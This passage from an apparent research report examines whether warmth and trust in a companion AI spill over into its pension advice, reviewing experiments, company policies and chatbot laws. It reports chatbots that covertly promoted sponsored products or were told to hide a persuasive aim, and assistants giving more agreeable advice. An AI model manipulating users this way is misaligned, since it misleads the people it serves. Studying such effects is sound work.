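Trust changed for every room when there was one voice, but with four voices it fell for the living room and didn't detectably change for the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encourage component-specific trust.

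In the one-voice house, however, students lost trust in the living room but gained about 19 points of trust in the rooms that still worked, so distrust did not spread. With four voices, trust in those working rooms did not rise. The experiment therefore can't show that four voices would prevent the loss of trust seen in the gauge experiments.

The rise also made trust more accurate, since the other three rooms never failed. Students with one voice ended up trusting the working rooms 44 points more than the faulty one, compared with 18 points for students with four voices. One voice was therefore better for helping students tell working rooms from faulty ones. Lopez and colleagues accept that the one-voice students may have been better calibrated, but still interpret the result as system-wide trust because ratings of a room changed when its own reliability had not.

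One explanation for the rise is contrast. Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a reliable component seemed more trustworthy beside an unreliable one. Another explanation, which they did not test, is that students may have found the assistant's reports of success more believable because it admitted its mistakes. After each failure it said, "I was not able to correctly adjust the lights". In the four-voice house, only the living-room assistant made mistakes and admitted them. The study also had no group for whom every room kept working, so we can't tell how much trust would have risen with practice alone.

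The number of voices had no detectable effect on how often students used the assistants, though the table shows that average use of the working rooms rose by 17 points with one voice and hardly changed with four. With 41 students in each group, and large differences between students, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Students also had little reason to be careful, since they were confident they could do the job themselves and lost nothing if a lamp was too bright.

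### Drones that looked different

Other attempts to separate the parts of a system have been less successful. In 2018, Kluck and colleagues tried making the parts look different. As Lopez and colleagues describe the experiment, participants identified targets with the help of four drones. The drones looked alike for half of the participants and differed in colour, size and wing shape for the rest. Trust spread between the drones in both groups. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people noticed the differences but still saw each one as just another drone.

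In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had participants supervise four drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. Feedback on each drone only partly helped participants judge the drones separately. When one drone was inaccurate, participants rated the other three as less trustworthy and spent more time checking their pictures, although those three were always right and participants had information about performance.

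Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, gives more detail on an experiment with the same set-up and 161 students. For some students, one of the four drones was only 70% accurate. Some knew each drone's accuracy from the start and learned after every response whether they had been right. Others had neither piece of information, and they trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. The informed students gave trust ratings that matched the drones' accuracy better, but their decisions improved only slightly.

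Experience may help more than appearance. PsyPost reports a study in which experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. Lopez and colleagues also note that most experiments on the subject last less than an hour, and that the few lasting several days are among the small number in which people kept their trust in each part separate. A man who has used an assistant for six weeks has had much more time with it than these participants had, but he hasn't been able to see when it was wrong.

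The voices may have worked better than the drones' paintwork because a voice suggests a separate person. The tasks could also explain the difference. Lopez and colleagues point out that earlier participants were often short of time or busy with a second job, which may have left them little choice but to treat the machines as a group. Someone asking an assistant about his pension at home has time to think, as the students with the lights did.

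### A separate adviser

The most direct way to apply the voice experiment would be to give the assistant two personas. The man would talk about his divorce to one called Anna. When he asked about his pension, the app would open a different screen with a second persona, which would have its own name and voice. If he thought of this adviser as someone new, his fondness for Anna might not affect how he judged the advice.

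Companies can already build something like this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, allows a business that builds a product on Claude to give it a persona. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, would have complicated a change of voice mid-conversation. An assistant was supposed to speak only in the preset voice that the user or developer had selected, though it could vary its tone and pace.

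The voice experiment is weak support for this remedy because it tested whether a failure in one room affected trust in others, whereas a companion's influence would come from good experiences. Users would also bring some trust to a new persona. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, most students followed an assistant's advice in their first conversation with it. Using two personas might stop whatever trust the man gained by confiding in Anna from carrying over to the adviser, but he could still trust the adviser too much.

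Separating the personas would also discard useful evidence about the model behind both, such as Anna's candour about his marriage or a bad mistake the adviser makes about tax. For competence, treating the two as unrelated means setting ρ in the earlier formula to zero.

A simpler version would keep one assistant but give it an "advice mode" with a different layout. This would be more honest about the fact that the same system provides both companionship and advice, but it resembles painting the drones different colours. He might see the new layout and still think he was talking to Anna.

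### Would two personas look like two experts?

The main objection to personas is that users could mistake them for independent experts. If the pensions adviser recommends the transfer and Anna agrees, the man may think he has a second opinion, even though both answers came from the same model.

The mistake could matter a good deal. Suppose that the choice is simply to move the pension or leave it, that neither is more likely to be right at the outset, and that an adviser picks the better option 60% of the time. If two independent advisers agree, the chance that they are right is

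0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.52 = 69%

If three independent advisers are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the chance that they are right when they all agree is 77%. But if one model answers under two or three names and always gives the same answer, the chance stays at 60%. Models vary somewhat from one conversation to the next, so asking again might catch a careless slip, but it is much less likely to catch a rule that the model has learned wrongly.

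Calling a persona an expert probably won't supply the missing knowledge either. *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation* (2025) found that giving specialist roles to groups of language models significantly improved their performance on tasks that required reasoning about a context, but had little effect on tasks that depended mainly on recalling facts or on mathematics. A "pensions expert" might therefore be better at relating the options to the man's circumstances, but no better at recalling the transfer rules. The study didn't measure what users believed about the models.

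A company could answer this objection by making the specialisation real. It could connect the adviser to current pension rules and a calculator, have it ask about guarantees before it answers, and test it on pension cases. A different name would then mark a difference in reliability. The company could also state on the adviser's first screen that it runs on the same model as Anna. Users might still see the two as separate, since earlier research cited by Lopez and colleagues found that people can treat several voices as distinct even when they come from one device.

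An experiment could decide between the objection and the reply. After weeks of emotional conversation with the same companion, participants would answer the pension questions from the experiment proposed earlier. The same advice would come from one of three sources:

1. the companion itself
2. a new persona with its own name and voice
3. the same new persona, introduced as running on the companion's model

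Participants would then get a second answer that agreed with the first, and could raise their stake. In the first group, the companion would repeat its own answer. In the other two, the companion would confirm the adviser's answer.

Personas would have helped if people followed fewer wrong answers but still followed most of the right ones they would have followed before. If both fell equally, the new persona would only have made people more wary. The objection would be correct if people raised their stakes more when two personas agreed than when one repeated itself. The reply would be correct if the introduction in the third group removed that extra confidence and people still made better choices.

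### A separate memory

An assistant that remembers someone's troubles can seem to know him, and he may feel that its advice is meant for him. If the adviser had no memory of the emotional conversations, its advice would no longer give him that feeling. It also couldn't mention his bad week or repeat an opinion he had expressed to Anna.

AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024) quotes OpenAI's warning about a new product, which says that an assistant that completes tasks while remembering key details creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". The warning was not an experimental result. In the five-day Google DeepMind study described earlier, repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how competent and close the AI seemed. A separate memory might therefore make little difference to someone who uses the assistant every evening, because he would still remember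 the conversations.

A complete separation could also make the advice worse. A divorce settlement may divide a pension, so an adviser that didn't know about the divorce might recommend a transfer at the wrong time. A better design would give the adviser the facts but not the emotional conversations they came from. Before answering, the adviser could ask the user whether it may use his age, the name of his old pension scheme and the fact that he is divorcing. He would then see which facts the answer depended on and could correct any that were wrong. It is unknown whether this would also make him judge the adviser more carefully.

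### A plainer tone

The assistant could also drop the praise, endearments and emojis when a question has serious consequences. The man would then have fewer pleasant cues to mistake for competence. Companies already adjust tone to context. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a January 2026 update that made ChatGPT's default model more conversational and better at adapting its tone, and a February update that made its replies "more measured and grounded". Users can also choose a base style and adjust warmth and emoji use in the settings. Unless those settings vary by subject, though, the man would have to remember to turn the warmth down before asking about money.

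The experiments on warmth give only modest reason to expect this to work. The warm search chatbot led people to accept more wrong answers but also more right ones, so people might accept fewer of both from a plainer one. In the flood-barrier experiment, the plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Formal language can sound authoritative, and the man might take a sudden switch from a friendly tone to a businesslike one as a sign that the assistant knows about pensions.

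Changing an assistant's tone also doesn't change the content of its advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreement with the user raised trust whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. An assistant that has noticed that the man hopes to move his savings could still approve the plan in dry prose. A plainer tone also wouldn't necessarily restore any accuracy that a model had lost when it was trained to be warm. It would be more useful for the assistant to state the best argument against the transfer before giving its view, because the man could then consider that argument as well as the assistant's tone.

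### Sending the user elsewhere

Referral means the man does not have to judge the assistant's pension knowledge. The assistant explains the issues and sends him to a pension specialist, the scheme's documents or a public guidance service. His trust in the assistant then affects only whether he takes up the referral, and his affection for it might make him more likely to do so.

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* has a rule of this kind for legal, medical and financial matters. The assistant should give information without the definitive advice that a licensed professional should provide, and should add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing such a professional. In one example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to give direct advice but says that broad index funds suit most people better than single stocks, suggests a professional and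 offers to set out the case for and against the shares. The spec treats a reply that only declines as a violation.

This rule comes closest to handling trust domain by domain, because it treats money differently from other subjects however close the user feels to the assistant. But even the approved reply contains a recommendation, and the man may act on it without making an appointment, which he may not be able to afford anyway. A referral is more likely to help if it names a free service and a question to ask, such as whether his old scheme guarantees an income for life.

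Automatic referrals can also fail. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rigid rule that can backfire. A user who has seen the same referral after every sad remark for six weeks might well skip it when it appears under a pension question, where it matters more.

The assistant could instead pass the question to a specialist model inside the same product. In October 2025, OpenAI described a similar router for distress, which sent sensitive parts of conversations to better-suited models, and said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Such routing might improve the answers, but a silent router makes several models look like one adviser, which is the opposite of the problem with personas, where one model can look like two. The man wouldn't know that a separate pension model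 existed, so he couldn't learn whether it was better or worse than the one that had consoled him.

### What the companies' own rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies on emotional reliance, but these mainly address people becoming too attached to an AI. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its *Model Spec*. Under this section, the assistant should support users' connections with other people, even when users see it as a companion. It must not encourage an exclusive bond or escalate closeness on its own initiative. If a user says she is lonely, for example, it may offer to talk but not say that she is special to it. It should also help people make their own decisions, so it shouldn't tell someone to leave a boyfriend.

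The section on closeness and the rule on financial advice don't refer to each other. An assistant could follow both and still give the man a friendly, well-hedged answer about his pension that he trusted because of the previous six weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", where guidance on how an assistant's reliability varies between subjects would fit naturally.

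OpenAI also measures emotional reliance, but in a way that would miss most spillover. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the target as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the earlier version. The man in the pension case now sleeps better and may see his friends as often as ever, so he would probably not be among the 0.15%, however much he overrated the pension advice.

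Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". One of its examples is someone who wants working code without a lesson in programming. Another is someone who relies on Claude for emotional support, which Claude should provide while showing that it cares about her having other support too. The same test could apply to the man's pension transfer. If he realised that he believed the advice mainly because the assistant had been kind about his divorce, he would probably not endorse relying on it. But Claude would have to recognise this from the conversation, and his question about the transfer might look like anyone else's.

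These documents describe aims, which a model may not meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the specification a formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match its constitution. Either company could check the pension case by asking a model the same question in a new conversation and at the end of a long emotional one. If the later answers were more agreeable, or less likely to mention lost guarantees, the company would have found a fault it could correct without changing how users feel about the model.

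## Can labels, warnings and laws restore domain-by-domain trust?

Labels and warnings can change how much people believe an AI, but nobody seems to have shown that they lead people to trust the same AI differently on different subjects. The laws on companion chatbots mostly require a notice that the chatbot isn't human. The man with the pension question already knows his assistant isn't human, but not how often it is right about pensions.

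### What a disclosure can correct

A company could disclose four things to him, each of which bears on a different belief.

| What the company discloses | Belief it should correct | What he still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser is an AI | That a person who cares about him is replying | How accurate it is, or who profits |
| It can be wrong | That it is competent at everything | Which subjects it is bad at |
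| It gives sound answers to about 60% of pension questions | That it is as good on pensions as on other subjects | Whether this answer is a sound one |
| The company earns commission on pension transfers | That the advice is disinterested | How much the assistant knows |

In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the two notices about accuracy concern ability. The notice about commission concerns benevolence and integrity, and the notice that the adviser is an AI mostly concerns benevolence.

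A general warning that AI makes mistakes is the easiest to write, but it applies equally to every domain. The man expects 90% accuracy on both subjects, which is right for relationships but 30 points too high for pensions. Suppose a warning lowers both expectations by 15 points. He is now 15 points too trusting on pensions and 15 points too doubtful on relationships, so his errors still add up to 30 points. The warning may still help him, because bad pension advice could do him more harm. But to be well calibrated on both subjects, he needs a reason to lower his trust in the pension advice alone.

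### Do confidence labels help people spot wrong answers?

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, either correctly or incorrectly. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

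Some screenshots had no indicator of reliability. The others had a short text label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage, source icons alone, or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. The indicators that expressed confidence showed it as either high or low (85% or 30% in the percentage version).

On a five-point scale for accuracy, people rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The marked confidence level and the answer's correctness therefore had similarly small effects on the ratings.

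The format of the indicator mattered even less. People trusted chatbots with a text label or source icons slightly more than those with a percentage, but the difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. After that, their trust was almost two standard deviations higher in a chatbot that had been right than in one that had been wrong.

The indicators did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People shown high confidence and people shown low confidence did about equally well. This was partly a result of the study's design. The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the indicators couldn't help anyone detect errors.

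We can use the ratings to estimate the effect of an accurate label. If every right answer had a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, the two gaps would add up, and people would rate right answers about 0.3 points above wrong ones. If the label matched the truth 80% of the time, the difference would be about 0.25 points. That is more than 0.15, but still small on a five-point scale. These participants only looked at a screenshot, so labels might have more effect when people have a decision to make.

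Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject correct answers more often. Like a plainer tone, a warning can lower reliance without improving calibration.

People in the experiment already trusted the medical answers about a quarter of a standard deviation less than the gardening answers, whatever the indicator. But they had never confided in the chatbot, so their caution about medicine doesn't show how someone would judge a companion's advice. In a separate survey of 1,000 American users, 79% thought it important to know when an AI is unsure about health and 72% when it is unsure about financial planning, compared with 58% for relationship and family advice, so there is demand for warnings about financial advice.

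People also disagree about what "85% confident" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A label intended to encourage checking might lead users like her to check less.

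### A "Sponsored" label in a chatbot shop

In one realistic test, disclosing whose interests an adviser served did little to help people discount biased advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book, either through a search page or with a chatbot's help. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

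| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that argued for sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that argued for them while hiding its aim | 40.7% |

The share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning together, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the label and warning may still have had an effect. The researchers also tested the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups could have differed in other ways.

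The chatbot's arguments had raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 points, compared with just showing those books first. The observed fall removed about a sixth of that increase, and even a 12-point fall would have removed only about a third.

Many people who saw the labels didn't connect them with the chatbot's behaviour. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. They scored each person by the share of named books that were sponsored, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average was 35.1% with labels and 17.9% without. The researchers suggest that people saw that a book was sponsored but didn't realise that the chatbot was praising it as part of the promotion. The chatbot occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

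Participants' later choices support this explanation. They could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and could reconsider after the researchers described the experiment. The share keeping the book then fell by about 5 percentage points in the labelled group, much as it did in the unlabelled group. Participants seem to have learned something from the researchers that they had not learned from the labels.

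But ignoring the label wasn't necessarily a mistake. Sponsorship was random, so sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and people had little to lose by choosing one with an appealing description. A company that earns commission on pension transfers might recommend them to people who should keep their current pension, and ignoring the disclosure would then cost those people much more.

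### A warning about the chatbot's aim

A more explicit disclosure worked better when the chatbot was trying to change people's political opinions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 UK adults rated a policy, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the researchers randomly varied what people knew about it.

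One group saw no notice. Another saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. The third saw the same identification and a warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The third group's card also named the policy the chatbot would support, quoted its instructions and disclosed that it had been told not to reveal its aim.

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
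|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| The chatbot is an AI | 13.1 |
| The chatbot is an AI with instructions to persuade | 6.3 |

Telling people the chatbot was an AI made no practical difference to its influence, while disclosing its aim roughly halved it. Almost everyone remembered the AI notice, but it added little, since at least 98% of people in every group knew afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. The notice also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt about the chatbot, although similar reminders lowered cognitive trust among CompanionSim's American raters.

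People who knew the chatbot's aim argued against it more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't become noticeably angrier. This suggests that the disclosure made them examine the arguments more critically. However, the researchers measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they can't show that the reactions caused it.

The experiment doesn't show that people made better judgements, because the policies had no agreed right answer and some of the arguments people resisted may have been sound. To test calibration, researchers would have to give the same warning before both sound and unsound advice and see whether people rejected more of the unsound advice.

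### Why did one warning work better?

Both experiments disclosed that the chatbot had a purpose, so disclosure alone can't explain the difference between their results. The shoppers knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books. But the political card was more specific, because it described what the chatbot would try to do to the reader and how, while the shopping label described the status of a book. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole card at once, so we can't tell whether the stated aim, the quoted instructions or the order to conceal them had the most effect.

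The decisions also differed. A person who distrusts a chatbot's political argument can keep her existing opinion, but a distrustful shopper still has to choose a book and may have no other information about it. The man with the pension is more like the shopper because he has no strong opinion about transfers. However, he could leave his pension where it is while he finds out more, and he has a much stronger reason than the shopper to do so.

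The political experiment could also detect smaller effects because it measured each person's opinion before and after the conversation. This partly explains why one result was "significant" and the other was not. To find out how much of the contrast depends on the wording, researchers could compare the ordinary label with a card that shows shoppers the chatbot's actual sales instructions.

Disclosing interests helps only if there is an interest to disclose. If the man's assistant gives bad advice because it doesn't know the transfer rules, the company could truthfully tell him that it earns nothing from the transfer. That might increase his trust, since he could mistake a lack of bias for knowledge. No experiment described here tested this.

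### When disclosure makes advice harder to refuse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also increase compliance. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) studied people whose human advisers stood to gain if they followed the advice. When the adviser disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to comply. Refusing could look like an accusation of bias, and it would deny the adviser a benefit that both of them now knew about.

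The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later. These findings suggest that the app should put its commission notice outside the conversation, so that the notice doesn't seem to come from the companion. Such a notice also avoids making one model look like two experts, as separate personas can.

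It isn't clear that people feel the same pressure with software. The man decides alone at home, and he may not worry about being rude to a program. But someone who has relied on an assistant through a divorce may feel ungrateful if he rejects its advice. An experiment could compare how often people reject advice after a disclosure from a familiar companion, a new assistant or the app itself.

### What the law requires

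Laws on companion chatbots mainly aim to protect people at risk of self-harm and people who might mistake a chatbot for a human. California, New York and the European Union have each passed rules that could apply to an assistant like the man's.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243*, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, defines a companion chatbot partly as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose assistant that remembers users' troubles and consoles them would probably count as a companion chatbot.

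As passed in 2025, the law requires a company to tell users that its chatbot isn't human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that they are talking to an AI, then remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also publish its protocol for handling suicidal thoughts, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027 it must report each year on how often it referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

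California has since added to these duties with a law approved on 10 September 2026, which amends the section containing the notices and adds a new chapter (GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026, reproduces its opening). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Some of these protections could therefore cover adults, but they are about children's safety, and none of those reported concerns the accuracy of advice.

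New York requires a notice even when nobody is likely to be misled. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires companies to take reasonable steps to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. A separate bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, would prohibit companion features considered unsafe for minors.

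Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI. As adopted in 2024, it makes an exception where this is already obvious.

| Rule | What it requires a company to tell an adult | Information about accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 as passed | That the chatbot isn't human, if a reasonable person would be misled | None |
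| New York, Section 1702 | That the user isn't communicating with a human | None |
| European Union, Article 50(1) | That the user is interacting with an AI | None |

None of the three would help the man judge how much to trust the pension advice. In California, he might see no notice that the assistant is an AI, because he already knows. In New York, he would have read the same notice perhaps 35 times by the evening he asked about his pension. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their more effective disclosure might become less effective as people get used to it.

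The New York rule requires reminders at set intervals, but the risk of spillover arises when the user changes the subject. A law could instead require a notice when a user of a companion product first asks about money, health or legal matters. The notice would appear less often, and when the user could use it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the timing matters.

Existing law offers some models for better disclosure. California's crisis reports show that a legislature can make companies count and publish something. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain the main reasons for the targeting. Those rules don't cover chatbots, but similar ones could make a company disclose that it earns commission or has told its assistant to favour a product.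 SB 243 also leaves other legal duties in place, so consumer or financial law might still give the man a remedy for bad advice. That would help him after a loss, but not in deciding beforehand how far to trust the assistant.

### A disclosure about pensions

A useful notice would give the assistant's record on the subject, describe its most serious mistakes and suggest what to do next. The app could show something like this above the man's first pension answer, with invented figures:

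> In our November 2026 tests, this assistant gave sound answers to about 6 in 10 questions about moving a workplace pension. Its most serious mistakes involved schemes that guarantee an income for life. You can't judge its pension advice by how well it has helped you with other subjects. We earn nothing if you transfer. Before you decide, your scheme can tell you what guarantees you would lose.

The sentence about other subjects is meant to counter spillover. The notice gives a test result instead of a "confidence" level because Warren and colleagues' interviewees understood confidence in many different ways. The man can't learn from the test result whether this particular answer is sound. A confidence score for each answer could help him judge that, but only if the score had proved accurate on pension questions.

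To make the notice true, a company would need several kinds of data.

1. **Questions that users really ask.** Exam questions usually contain all the relevant facts, whereas a user may not mention that his old scheme guarantees an income. The company would need a representative sample of real questions, with users' permission and personal details removed.
2. **A standard for sound answers.** Independent pension specialists would have to judge each answer and record where they disagree. They would also need to count refusals separately, or the company could improve its score by declining every hard question.
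3. **Tests under the conditions of use.** The company should test the assistant with its usual personality and memory, including after long emotional conversations, because a test in a fresh, neutral one could overstate its accuracy.
4. **A reliable way to recognise the subject.** A question about moving a pension before a divorce is final belongs to two domains. If the software classified it as relationship advice, the notice would not appear.
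5. **Records of commercial interests.** To promise that it earns nothing, the company would have to check its commissions, partnerships and instructions to the model, and let an outside auditor inspect them.

The number of questions matters too. For an assistant that is right a share p of the time on n independent test questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If p is 0.6, 100 questions give a margin of about 10 percentage points and 400 give about 5. The company would need another 400 questions to be equally precise about schemes with guarantees, and more for each further type of pension. It would have to repeat the tests and update the date in the notice whenever it changed the model or the rules changed.

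In some domains, accuracy can't be expressed as a percentage. Relationship advice, for example, seldom has an agreed right answer, so a company that claimed 90% accuracy would have to explain what it had counted. Saying that no such figure exists would be more honest, but users might then take the lack of a low score as a good sign.

Finally, the company would need to test whether the notice works. It could give people asking about pensions a mix of right and wrong answers, show the notice to a random half of them, and record which advice they follow and whether they contact their pension scheme first. Because the notice describes pension advice in general, it might reduce reliance on right and wrong answers equally. Its main benefit would then come from people who checked with their scheme. The company could measure that benefit by comparing how many people in each group avoided a bad transfer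 and how many missed a good one.
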